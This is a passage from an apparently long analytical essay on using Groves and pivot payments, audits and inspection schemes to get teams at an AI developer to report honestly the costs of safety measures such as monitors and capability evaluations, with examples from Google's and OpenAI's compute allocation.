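2. Each participant answers a set of questions of the form "would you rather have this or that?" The planner chooses the comparisons that reveal most about the weights.
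3. The planner estimates the weights that best fit the answers. It assumes that people choose almost at random when two options are nearly equal and almost always pick the better one when the gap is large.
4. The planner uses the estimated costs to choose an option and calculate the payments.

The scheme is only approximately truthful. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a participant can gain only a small amount by answering dishonestly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit is proportional to *d*/√*K*, where *d* is the number of features and *K* the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The same limit applies to how much an honest participant can lose. Added up over all participants, it also bounds how far the decision can fall short of the best one.

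They also simulated the scheme with invented households whose true weights were between 0.1 and 0.5. After each household had answered 1,000 questions, one that answered as if its weights were 0.1 higher gained at most 0.19 if the planner paid it its estimated cost, and at most 0.03 under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments.

No team lead will answer 1,000 questions about one safety measure. With four features, the guarantee requires at least 11 questions, which is realistic, but the possible error would be much larger than with 1,000. The weights must also stay fixed while the planner learns them, but a week's delay matters far more to a product team just before a launch than just after one. The method also doesn't measure how much a team values credits, since Landolt and colleagues assume that a participant's payoff is payment minus cost. It suits a team that would trade costs for credits one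 for one but finds its costs hard to express.

### Teams that want the measure anyway

Some people at AI developers care enough about safety to change employers over it. Fortune (2024) reported that two of OpenAI's cofounders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, left that year to focus more on safe AI, and that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August.

Groves payments can accommodate a team that wants a safety measure, provided the risk owner accepts negative reports and counts each benefit once. In the earlier case, a monitor costs 110 in all, including 20 for a product team that would lose customers worth 30 without it. With Groves payments, the product team's truthful report is its cost minus its benefit, 20 − 30 = −10. The reported total falls to 80, which is less than the harm reduction of 100, so the monitor goes ahead. This is a mistake because the 100 already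 includes the 30 in lost customers. If the risk owner subtracts that 30 and compares the 80 with the remaining 70, they correctly reject the monitor.

This correction is feasible for lost customers because they appear in somebody's accounts. It is much harder when engineers want the monitor because they worry about harm to the public. The risk owner has probably counted that harm already, but when a team reports a low cost, the risk owner can't tell how much of that is due to this worry and how much to the cost being low.

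Paying people for something they regard as a duty may also make them less willing to do it, which economists call crowding out. In a 1993 survey reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store whether they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. When the question included compensation for every resident, only 24.6% said yes.

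Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports a field study in which six of ten day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service.

Payment doesn't always backfire. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that offering gifts brought in more donors, though some of them would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive.

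If crowding out happened at an AI developer, it would raise the costs that the payments are meant to reveal. Suppose A puts its cost at 30 when it sees the monitor as part of its job, but at 45 once it sees the monitor as a service it sells. A would truthfully report 45, the total would reach 105, and the developer would go without a monitor it could have had by asking for it without offering payment. The greater worry is work that nobody checks and the payments don't reward, such as looking carefully into the monitor's alerts.

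None of these studies involved engineers or computing credits, and a credit for a team's project may feel less like a bribe than cash for its members. But the pivot payment somewhat resembles the day-care fine, because a team pays for stopping a measure. The Haifa result suggests that if a trial of the payments weakened people's sense of duty, ending the trial might not restore it.

### Google's internal market for chips

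At least one large AI lab has used an internal currency for chips. According to The Star, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs until 2023, each received credits to buy chips. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who both worked at Google, said the price moved with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Goldie called this "a powerful way that you could bond together and make something happen". Brain used the credits to share out chips, and no one has reported that it also used them to reward teams for being honest about what safety work costs.

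A floating price would complicate Groves payments. If the price of chip time doubles between when A reports its cost and when it spends its transfer, each credit buys half as much. A team that expects this will ask for more credits, as A did when it reported 60. The risk owner could promise a fixed amount of chip time instead of a fixed number of credits, but the developer would then bear the risk of a rising price, and chip time would still be worth more to a team in some weeks than in others.

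Pooling helps the risk owner because it brings teams' preferences closer to quasi-linear. If a team trusts the others to lend in return, it can lend credits it can't use this month and borrow later, so its last credit is worth nearly as much to it as its first.

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which was managed more from the top down. Individual researchers still have a pool of computing power, Dai said, but it shrinks when the company is training large models. Those who want more tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model, because leaders find such requests easier to justify. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. Google describes its process as rigorous and says it balances the needs of current customers and users against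 long-term research.

DeepMind as a whole gets priority over Google's cloud business for the company's chips. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that DeepMind's research and frontier models come first, even though this means "forgoing short-term revenues" (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't disclosed how large a part.

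Under this kind of central allocation, credits would probably work badly as payment. The team behind the main training run gets its chips anyway, so extra credits are worth little to it. If it valued a credit at a tenth of a unit, its truthful asking price for a cost of 30 units would be 300 credits, and it would block almost any measure. A side project would want more chips but might find none to buy while a large run is under way. Credits work as payment only if they give a team chips it wouldn't otherwise get, at a time when it needs them.

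OpenAI also has a top-down system. Its researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). One person quoted in the article said things become "increasingly political" for those outside the central teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description and said long-term foundational research gets most of the company's computing power.

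### Cash, chips, people or time

A risk owner could pay teams in at least four ways:

| Means of payment | What it is worth to a team | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | Depends on how well paid the members already are | Its face value |
| Computing credits | A lot if chips hold up the team's work, little if it has first call on them | Whatever other teams would have done with the chips |
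| Headcount | Depends on how soon new people become useful | Pay, hiring and management time |
| Schedule relief | Directly makes up for delay | Delay for anyone waiting on the team |

**Cash** has the advantage that each dollar paid costs the developer a dollar. But the measure harms a team's project, while the bonus goes to the team's members, who may value it very differently. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, roughly estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars. In the original example, A's transfer of 40 stands for $4 million. Split equally among 20 people, that is $200,000 each, which would be a very large bonus for some researchers but hardly noticeable to the best paid. Cash is also the closest of the four to the payments in the crowding-out studies.

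**Computing credits** go to the project, and OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much researchers use. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, $4 million would cover 20 researchers for about 83 working days. In mid-August, OpenAI's median was just over $600 a day, so the same sum would have lasted nearly four times as long. The heaviest tenth of users were already above $7,000 a day, and 20 of them would have spent it in less than six weeks.

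These amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for customers, not on what the computing costs the company, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work is valuable. But the amounts do suggest that a credit scheme would need frequent repricing and that teams would disagree about what a credit is worth.

Teams will also discount credits that may never arrive. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the computing power it had secured. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less. One said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or something else. If A thinks it has only an even chance of receiving its credits, and doesn't mind the gamble, it will value each credit at half and ask for 60 again.

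**Headcount** comes in whole people, who take months to hire and train, so it is better suited to compensating a team for a lasting burden than for a one-off delay. Charging a team by taking people away would be disruptive. Researchers may also value headcount less than they once did. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and the median doesn't show how much teams differ, which a risk owner would have to know.

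**Schedule relief** is attractive because delay is often the largest cost and the hardest to value in credits. If the monitor sets A back by two weeks, extending A's deadline by two weeks removes much of the cost without anyone having to estimate it. It doesn't help if a rival launches in the meantime. It also isn't really a transfer in the Groves sense, because it can impose a cost on another team, which a Groves payment does not. If the product team is waiting for A's model, it loses the two weeks that A gains.

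A risk owner can avoid this by treating the relief as part of the measure. The teams then report their costs for the monitor with the original deadline and for the monitor with a later one. Suppose the extra time cuts A's cost from 30 to 10, leaves B's at 40 and raises the product team's from 20 to 35. The total falls from 90 to 85, so the later deadline is the better choice, and the credits only have to make up for the remaining costs.

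## When claimed costs cannot be verified

Groves payments work even if nobody can verify a team's claimed costs, because a team's report affects its transfer only by changing the decision. As Groves put it, the head of the organisation "need not know the quality of this information". Groves contrasted this with an ordinary job, where the boss pays employees who make the right decisions and fires the others. To do that, the boss must know which decisions were right, and in a complex organisation the boss often depends on the employees to find out.

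The risk owner still has to verify that the team did the work. A team's claimed cost is the figure in its report, its incurred cost is what it actually spends or loses on the measure, and delivery means that the measure is in place and works. How much the risk owner has to check depends on what the developer pays for:

| What the developer pays | What sets the amount | What the risk owner must verify |
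|---|---|---|
| Each team's claim | The team's own report | That the claim is honest and the team did the work |
| Each team's actual spending | The accounts | That the accounts are right, the spending was necessary and the team did the work |
| A Groves subsidy | H and the other teams' reports | That the team did the work |

### Paying for claims or for receipts

If the developer pays each team whatever it claims, teams have a reason to overstate their costs. If B and C honestly report costs totaling 60, A can claim 39 for work that costs it 30.

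A's Groves subsidy is 40, the most A could have claimed without blocking the monitor. In effect, the developer gives A what A could have got by exaggerating with perfect knowledge of the other reports, so A has no reason to exaggerate. Each team gains 10, which economists call an information rent. These gains total 30, which is what the developer pays to learn the teams' costs without checking them.

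When the monitor goes ahead, paying teams what they claim costs less than Groves subsidies, because the claims total at most 100 and the subsidies total 120. But if teams are paid what they claim, whether the monitor goes ahead depends on how well they guess each other's figures.

Reimbursing a team's actual costs requires good records, which a developer has for chips and wages but not for the cost of losing a week before a launch. Reimbursement also gives the team little reason to economise. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the US government covers a contractor's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. According to *Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), this gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". The government now prefers fixed prices. Since 15 July 2026, agencies have needed an approved justification before inviting bids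 for many other kinds of contract, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*. Like a fixed price, a Groves subsidy gives A a reason to economise, because A gets 40 whatever the work costs.

### How often to check that the work was done

Suppose A accepts 40 to run the monitor and then leaves it off, saving 30. The risk owner checks with probability *q*, and a check always shows whether the monitor ran. If a check shows that it didn't, A repays the 40 and pays a fine, *F*.

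1. If A does the work, its payoff is 40 − 30 = 10.
2. If A skips the work, its average payoff is 40 − *q*(40 + *F*).
3. A does at least as well by working if 10 ≥ 40 − *q*(40 + *F*), which means *q* ≥ 30/(40 + *F*).

With a fine of 60, the risk owner has to check 30% of the time, compared with 75% without a fine. The fine also matches the pollution tax of Dasgupta and colleagues, under which A went from receiving 40 to owing 60 if it left the monitor off.

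However, this formula uses A's private cost, which the risk owner doesn't know. If the risk owner used A's reported cost instead, a lower report would bring fewer checks, so A would have a reason to understate its cost.

A check rate of 30% can also encourage false reports. Suppose A's true cost is 45. If A reports honestly, the monitor doesn't go ahead and A gets nothing. If A claims 35 and never intends to run the monitor, A gets 40 and loses 100 if caught, for an average gain of 40 − 0.3 × 100 = 10. In the earlier case, claiming 35 cost A 5 because A had to do the work.

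The solution is to replace A's cost in the formula with its transfer, so that *q* = 40/(40 + *F*). Skipping the work then earns A nothing on average, whatever its cost. If its cost is below 40, it does better by working, and if its cost is above 40, it gains nothing by lying to get the job. The risk owner can work out this rate without relying on anything A says:

| Fine on top of repayment | Check rate if A's cost is known to be 30 | Check rate that works for any cost |
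|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 67% |
| 60 | 30% | 40% |
| 160 | 15% | 20% |
| 360 | 7.5% | 10% |

If one check in 20 wrongly fails a team that did the work, an honest A loses 2 on average in every row of the last column. It will therefore ask for about 32 instead of 30 to cover the risk. A risk owner may prefer the bottom row because it saves checking time, but with its fine of 360, the average loss comes from a small chance of losing 400, or $40 million, for something A didn't do. Few teams would readily accept that risk, and many wouldn't have the credits to pay.

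Under pivot payments, A receives nothing when the monitor goes ahead and so has nothing to repay. To keep the check rate at 40%, the risk owner would therefore have to raise the fine from 60 to 100.

### Work whose quality is hard to see

System logs can show whether a monitor ran, but it is much harder to tell whether a team properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. One team may spend three weeks trying to get the model to help with a cyberattack, while another tries a few obvious prompts, and both may report that they found nothing.

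Suppose A receives 40 for an evaluation that costs it 30 if thorough and 10 if shallow. Reviewers recognise one in four of the shallow evaluations they review, and A is fined 100 if caught. A shallow evaluation saves A 20, but each review of one costs A 25 on average. The risk owner therefore has to review at least 80% of evaluations to ensure that A doesn't gain from shallow work. If reviewers caught fewer than one in five, even reviewing every evaluation wouldn't be enough with this fine.

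Weak reviews also give teams a reason to misreport their costs. If a thorough evaluation would cost A 45, A shouldn't get the job. But A could claim 35, do the shallow version for 10, and still gain 5 on average (40 − 10 − 25), even if its work is reviewed every time.

A risk owner can better check a team's evaluations by having another team repeat a sample of them, or by planting a known weakness in a copy of the model and seeing whether the evaluation finds it. Both methods produce evidence that the evaluated team doesn't control, but they take skilled people and computing time.

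Poor work sometimes shows later, when a model does something that the evaluation should have caught. Garrett and Panova (2026), in *Regulating investments when both costs and need are private*, study a related problem in large infrastructure projects. The builder knows more than the regulator about a project's cost and how likely it is to be useful. Everyone eventually learns whether the project was useful, but the regulator can't punish the builder heavily because the regulator wants the builder to avoid a loss whatever happens.

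An AI developer would face a similar limit if it held back part of A's transfer for a year and had no other penalty, since A could lose only that part. It would also learn nothing about A's work if the model had no dangerous ability to find, or if another team concealed the incident that would have revealed such an ability.

### Effort to make safety work cheaper

Teams can often reduce the cost of a safety measure by preparing for it, and the risk owner may never see that effort. Suppose A could spend 3 on better tools to cut the cost of running the monitor from 30 to 20. Under the Groves subsidy, A would still receive 40, so it would gain 7. The developer would also gain 7 before transfers. If the developer instead reimbursed A's cost of running the monitor, A would pay 3 for the tools and the developer would keep the saving of 10.

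The incentive is also right when the effort changes the decision. If A's cost falls from 45 to 35, the total falls from 105 to 95 and the monitor goes ahead. A and the developer each gain 5, so both would find the tools worth buying at any price up to 5.

William Rogerson proved in 1992 that Groves payments lead people to make the right investments beforehand, according to *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023). *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) showed that a mechanism that always reaches an efficient decision leads to the right investments if and only if honesty is a dominant strategy. So if a risk owner chooses a mechanism that always reaches efficient decisions but makes honesty only a Nash equilibrium, teams may also put too much or too little effort into cutting costs.

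A risk owner with dozens of possible measures may use a rule of thumb instead of comparing every combination, which can also cause problems. Kominers (2022) reports that some methods come arbitrarily close to the best decision when people cannot invest beforehand, but when they can, these methods distort investment so badly that they guarantee nothing in the worst case.

So far, A's effort has affected only A's cost. But pre-training can make a monitor easier or harder for post-training to install. Suppose A could spend 2 on a cleaner interface that would cut B's cost from 40 to 30. Under the subsidy version, A's transfer would rise from 40 to 50, so A would spend the 2. Under pivot payments, A would receive nothing either way, so it would not spend the 2.

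Pivot payments can even reward A for raising B's cost. If A's cost is 45, A pays 40 for stopping the monitor. If A withholds its documentation and B's cost rises to 50, A pays only 30. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, prove that pivot payments generally fail to produce the right effort when one participant's hidden effort can affect others. When participants can influence one another in enough different ways, only the subsidies with *k* fixed in advance work. If each team's effort affects only its own cost, any version of the Groves payments works.

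### Managers who would rather work less

When headquarters pays a manager by a formula, the division's costs appear in the accounts, but the manager's own effort doesn't. In their 1984 paper, *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, Cohen and Loeb found that a reinterpreted Groves scheme still works when managers dislike effort, if there is no uncertainty and headquarters tries to maximise profit before deducting the managers' rewards. In this version, headquarters implicitly counts the managers' effort as a cost to the firm.

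Profit sharing does worse in their model. Honest reporting is generally no longer even a Nash equilibrium, and a manager may misreport to get a different share of the capital and then work less hard.

Later critics questioned whether headquarters should ignore what it pays its managers. Arnold and colleagues cite Kanodia's *Participative Budgets as Coordination and Motivational Devices* (1993), among other work, for the finding that the Groves scheme isn't optimal when headquarters faces both hidden costs and hidden effort. They add that firms don't pay managers this way in practice.

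Hofmann and Pfeiffer (2001), in *Investitionsbudgetierung und Anreizprobleme*, included both the cost of the payments and the managers' freedom to refuse. In their model, the best scheme usually departs from the ideal budgets and effort because achieving both costs too much. In most cases, the Groves scheme is therefore no better than third-best, though they found special cases in which the ideal budgets and effort are worth paying for.

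An example with hidden costs shows why headquarters might prefer some wrong decisions. Suppose B and C report 60, and A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60. After B's and C's costs, the monitor is worth 40 to the developer. A Groves subsidy pays A the full 40, so the developer keeps nothing. If the developer instead offers A a flat 30, A accepts a quarter of the time, and the developer keeps 10 each time. But another quarter of the time, A's cost is between 30 and 40, and the developer goes without a monitor worth more than it costs.

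That may be a sensible trade for a firm dividing up its capital. A risk owner should be more cautious, especially if H leaves out harm to the public, because the lost measures could then be worth much more than they appear.

### Using whatever evidence there is

A risk owner can often learn something about costs. If it can prove from logs and staffing records that the monitor costs A between 25 and 33, and the other teams report 60, the monitor should go ahead whatever the exact cost. The risk owner can then pay A 33 instead of 40, which saves the developer 7 without giving A any reason to lie.

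Audits can also encourage honest claims. When the developer pays claims, A gains 9 by claiming 39 instead of 30. If audits catch a false claim one time in ten and the fine is 100, the average fine is 10, which is more than A gains, so A does better to tell the truth. Arnold and colleagues found that occasional audits reduced misreporting in a laboratory test of the Groves scheme. Auditing claims about chip-hours may well be cheaper than paying Groves subsidies, but the cost of delay is much harder to audit.

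Caffera and Dubra (2007), in *Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth*, designed a scheme in which inspections can be almost useless and fines tiny. It relies on having at least two firms in each industry with the same costs:

1. Each firm reports what it would cost to reduce its pollution.
2. For each industry, the regulator sets the strictest pollution limit that the reports can justify.
3. The regulator inspects one firm in each industry, usually one whose report would have justified the loosest limit.
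4. The inspection has a small chance of revealing whether the report was true. If it was false, the firm pays a fine.

Suppose two product teams would each bear a cost of 20 for the same monitor, and both know it. The risk owner requires the monitor to cover less of their traffic if the cost is higher. If one team reports 20, the other can't loosen the requirement by claiming 30 and only risks a fine. If both claim 30, each is equally likely to face an inspection. A team that lowers its claim to 29.9 makes an inspection much less likely, and the requirement barely tightens. The other team then has the same reason to claim even less, so the only equilibrium is for both to report 20.

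In that equilibrium nobody pays a fine, so the scheme has no subsidies to fund. Caffera and Dubra argue that this makes it more practical than the Groves tax of Dasgupta and colleagues, which they consider too complicated. They point out that US firms already must describe their processes, equipment and costs to get a permit to discharge waste into water. In Uruguay, anyone who files a false declaration can go to prison.

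The scheme would suit a developer with several similar products better than one with a single pre-training team. The teams' costs don't have to be identical if everyone knows that they differ by a fixed amount. But if a team has no counterpart and the fines and inspections are weak, it will exaggerate its cost as much as it can, so the risk owner has to estimate that cost some other way.

Rounding could also make the scheme fail. Suppose teams report in whole units, and lowering a claim by one unit cuts the chance of an inspection from 50% to 10%. If inspections catch one lie in ten and the fine is 5, the lower claim saves the team only 0.2 on average. The team probably won't lower its claim if the tighter requirement would cost it more than that. Caffera and Dubra acknowledge that weak inspections and small fines work only if firms can choose from many possible reports. They also leave enforcement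 of the pollution limits to the regulator, so a risk owner using this scheme would still have to check that teams do the required work.

### Letting some teams exaggerate

Sometimes evidence rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. In *Little Green Lies*, Munro (2016) notes that a firm with a gleaming chimney and a new processing unit from a well-known supplier can't easily pretend to have the costs of an ageing competitor. In such cases, a regulator may do better by letting some firms lie.

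Suppose A's cost is 10, 20 or 30, and A can exaggerate it by up to 10 without the evidence exposing the lie. The developer wants the work done in every case. To make A honest, the developer has to pay 30 for every claim. If it paid less than 30 for a claim of 20, A would claim 30 when its cost was 20. If it paid less than 30 for a claim of 10, A would claim 20 when its cost was 10.

Now suppose the developer pays 11 for a claim of 10, nothing for a claim of 20, and 30 for a claim of 30:

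| A's true cost | Claims the evidence allows | Payment if every claim earns 30 | A's claim under the new payments | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 or 20 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 or 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When its cost is 20, A lies and receives 30, as before. But when its cost is 10, A can't credibly claim 30 and gets nothing for claiming 20, so it tells the truth and the developer saves 19.

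Munro tested the idea in a model with three types of firm, each of which can reduce pollution by a different amount. Raising the public money for each dollar the regulator pays wastes another 50 cents. In one example, with roughly a third of firms in each group, the best scheme under which all firms report honestly loses 24.2% of the benefit that a fully informed regulator could achieve. If firms can exaggerate by only one step, a scheme under which some firms lie loses only 4.5%.

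The advantage disappears if firms can get away with any claim, or if there are only two types of firm. It can also disappear if firms with middling costs are common, because they get the contract meant for high-cost firms and so do less to reduce pollution. The regulator may lose more from this than it saves on payments.

According to *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta, like Munro, found cases in which the best selection rules lead people to falsify information. But to use such a rule, a risk owner would have to know quite precisely which exaggerations each team could get away with. If team A could in fact claim 30 when its cost was 10, it would, and the saving would be lost.

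The reports would also be less useful for other purposes. Munro warns that researchers who assume firms report honestly may misjudge their costs. A risk owner who used A's claim of 30 to plan next year's safety work could make the same mistake and drop a measure that would have cost A only 20.

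## Who pays, and whether the risk owner keeps to the rule

In the monitor example, A received 40, B 50 and C 30, a total of 120 for a monitor that costs the teams 90 and prevents harm worth 100. The proof that each team does best by reporting its costs honestly assumed that the risk owner could find the 120 and would pay it as promised, but either assumption could be false.

### How the bill grows

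A team's subsidy is H minus the other teams' costs. That equals the team's own cost plus the measure's net benefit, H − total cost. With *n* teams, the subsidies add up to the total cost plus *n* times the net benefit, which is the same as

bill = H + (*n* − 1)(H − total cost).

For three teams, that is 100 + 2 × 10 = 120. If 30 teams shared the same total cost of 90, the bill would be 100 + 29 × 10 = 390, because each team would receive the full net benefit of 10. The developer also pays more when a measure has a higher net benefit. If the monitor cost the three teams only 45 in all, the developer would owe them 100 + 2 × 55 = 210.

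The risk owner could save money by charging each team a levy. The levy is part of *k* in the proof, so it doesn't affect honesty as long as no team can influence its own levy. Charging each of the three teams 10 would cut the bill to 90, and each team would exactly cover its cost. But 10 is the net benefit, which the risk owner learns only from the reports. If the risk owner calculated the levy from the reports, A's transfer would equal A's claim, and A would have a reason to inflate it.

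The risk owner could instead guess, and announce a levy of 10 before anyone reports. It then has to collect the levy even if the measure fails. Otherwise A would get only 30 for letting the monitor go ahead, and would block it if its cost were 35. How the teams fare depends on the guess:

| Total cost | Subsidies | Bill after levies | Each team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 160 | 130 | 20 |
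| 90 | 120 | 90 | 0 |
| 98 | 104 | 74 | −8 |
| 105 (no monitor) | 0 | −30 | −10 |

### Why no levy can fix the bill in advance

A more elaborate levy might vary with the other teams' reports. To see why that fails too, take a filter with an H of 100 that affects only two teams, D and E. Each team's cost could be anywhere from 30 to 60. These are the subsidies at the extremes:

| D's cost | E's cost | Does the filter go ahead? | D's subsidy | E's subsidy | Total |
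|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Yes | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 30 | 60 | Yes | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 60 | 30 | Yes | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 60 | 60 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No set of levies can make the final bill the same in every row. D's levy can depend only on E's report, and E's only on D's, so each has one levy for when the other reports 30 and another for when the other reports 60. The top and bottom rows together use each of these four levies once, and so do the two middle rows, so the total levy is the same for both pairs. For the bill to be the same in every row, the total subsidy would also have to be the same for both pairs, but it is 140 for the top and bottom rows and 220 for the middle two. The same check rules out a bill of exactly 100 whenever the filter goes ahead and nothing otherwise.

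Budget balance means that transfers add up to a sum fixed in advance. Baliga and Maskin credit Green and Laffont with proving in 1979 that no Groves scheme is balanced. Only Groves payments both make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to the right decision, so a risk owner who wants both must give up budget balance. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, showed that any mechanism nobody can manipulate falls short of the best outcome "virtually everywhere". The outcome here includes the money, so a mechanism that makes the right decision still falls short if it leaves a surplus that nobody receives.

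There are exceptions. If the decision is how much of something to provide and everyone agrees on the best amount, the decision-maker can choose that amount and pay nobody. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) excludes such cases by assuming that a participant can always shift the amount by slightly changing its report. Under that assumption, balance is impossible with two participants.

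With three or more teams, the levies can cover the bill exactly if everyone's payoff is quadratic in the amount of safety work. This holds, for example, for a monitor whose coverage the risk owner can vary, if the cost of each extra hour rises linearly at the same rate for every team. The bill is then a sum of terms that each involve at most two teams' reports, so the risk owner can put each term into the levy of a third team. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that this is the only interesting exception. The exception doesn't help with a yes-or-no choice like the filter.

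The impossibility also applies only to payments among the teams that report costs. A developer can cover the bill from a central budget, or from a division with no cost to report, without giving anyone a reason to lie. However, it can't know the size of the bill in advance.

### Making the teams bear the cost

Pivot payments never leave the developer with a deficit. In the monitor example the payments come to zero, and the three teams bear the whole 90 themselves. The developer can order the teams to take part, but a team that expects to lose can install the monitor slowly, raise technical objections or lobby the risk owner's boss.

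Offering a reluctant team better terms can encourage other teams to hold out too. In Baliga and Maskin's pollution model, if communities expected attractive offers for staying out of an agreement, all of them would delay joining. If ten similar communities each acted alone, their total cut in pollution would be about a hundredth of the optimal cut.

To guarantee that no team ever ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed the measure, the risk owner can't set *k* below zero, because A receives only *k* if its cost is high enough to stop the monitor. The cheapest Groves payments that give this guarantee are therefore the original subsidies, at 120. Only evidence that limits how high A's cost could be can lower this figure.

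The developer could spend less by promising only to cover what each team expects to lose over a typical year. It could use pivot payments and give each team a fixed yearly allowance for safety work large enough to cover those expected losses, though a team might still lose on a particular measure. The allowance must not depend on the team's own reports, which becomes difficult to ensure when setting the next year's allowance.

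### Balancing the budget by relying on the other teams' honesty

Dasgupta and colleagues noted that a regulator who needs a balanced budget has to give up dominant strategies and accept an equilibrium in which each firm is honest only because it expects the others to be. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a scheme that balances the budget this way in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. Baliga and Maskin call it an "expected Groves scheme" and say Kenneth Arrow also proposed it.

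Suppose D and E each have a cost of either 30 or 60, with equal odds, and everyone knows the odds.

1. For each report D could make, the risk owner works out what the decision would be worth to everyone else on average. It uses the odds for E's cost, not E's actual report. If D reports 30, the filter always goes ahead and is worth 70 or 40 to the others, or 55 on average. If D reports 60, the filter goes ahead only half the time and is then worth 70, which averages 35.
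2. D receives that average, and E pays it.
3. E receives a payment calculated in the same way, and D pays it.

If both teams make the same report, the payments cancel out. If one reports 30 and the other 60, the team that reported 60 pays 20 to the other team. The transfers always add up to zero.

D can't change what it pays E. Leaving that amount out, these are D's average payoffs if E is honest:

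| D's cost | If D reports 30 | If D reports 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 − 30 = 25 | 35 − 15 = 20 |
| 60 | 55 − 60 = −5 | 35 − 30 = 5 |

Honesty is best in both rows. But suppose D's cost is 30 and D expects E to claim 60 whatever E's true cost is. If D is honest, it still gets 25. If it also claims 60, the developer doesn't get the filter and D gets 35. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both teams always to claim 60, and then the developer never gets the filter. Baliga and Maskin warn that the scheme can have more than one equilibrium.

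The odds also have to be right. If D's cost is 30, D does better by exaggerating it when D puts the chance that E's cost is 60 above two in three and the official odds are lower. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's main result assumes that a team's own cost reveals nothing about the others' costs, a condition they call "very restrictive". At an AI developer, a shortage of chips could raise every team's costs at once, so a team with a high cost would expect the others' costs to be high too. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also proved that a weaker condition is enough when the number of possible costs is limited. *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a later survey by d'Aspremont, Cremer and Gerard-Varet, concluded that efficient schemes of this kind can "nearly always" be built by adding a budget-balancing part to Groves payments. A risk owner would still have to know what the teams believe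 about each other.

The developer can make the scheme more acceptable by adding a fixed 40 for each team, so that neither team loses on average. The developer then always pays 80, whereas the Groves subsidies cost it 0, 110 or 140. But it owes the 80 even when there is no filter. A team with a cost of 60 can still lose money, because it gets only 20 if the other team reports 30.

### Giving some of the money back

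When the teams pay charges, the risk owner may want to return as much of the money as it can. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for Groves payments that keep charges low without running a deficit, in problems such as sharing take-off slots among airlines.

Suppose four teams want the one early slot for the safety tests that every model must pass before launch. The slot is worth 50, 40, 30 and 20 to them. In a second-price auction, the first team wins and pays 40. The risk owner can then give each team a quarter of the second-highest bid among the other three teams. The rebates are 7.5, 7.5, 10 and 10, which returns 35 of the 40. No team can influence its own rebate, so bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy. The rebates never total more than the winner paid, because the second-highest of any three bids is at most the second-highest of all four.

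The same idea fails for the monitor. When the costs are 45, 40 and 20, the pivot charges total 90. But if A had reported 30, the monitor would have gone ahead and there would have been no charges to return. A's rebate can't depend on A's report, so the risk owner can't promise A any rebate without risking a deficit or charging another team more. The same applies to B and C, since each could also have made the monitor go ahead by reporting a lower cost.

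Another option is to give the charges to a team whose report doesn't count. The risk owner could assume that C's cost is 20, ignore C's report, and pass on to C anything A and B pay. The payments then sum to zero, and A and B still do best by reporting their costs honestly. But if C's true cost is 35 and the others' costs are 30 and 40, the developer gets a monitor that costs 105. Ignoring one team matters less when there are dozens of teams.

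The developer can also keep the charges, since it has no private cost to report. This is simpler than any rebate, but it gives whoever manages the money a reason to want larger charges.

### Paying in points

A developer can award 390 points as easily as 120. When discussing ordinary wages and profit shares, Groves suggested that treating compensation as a "success indicator" may be simpler than treating it as money. Such indicators don't have to add up to any particular share of the organisation's payoff.

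The points must still be worth something to the teams. If the monitor takes up three weeks of a team's time and the team receives 40 worthless points, it hasn't been compensated, so it will report whatever figure stops the monitor.

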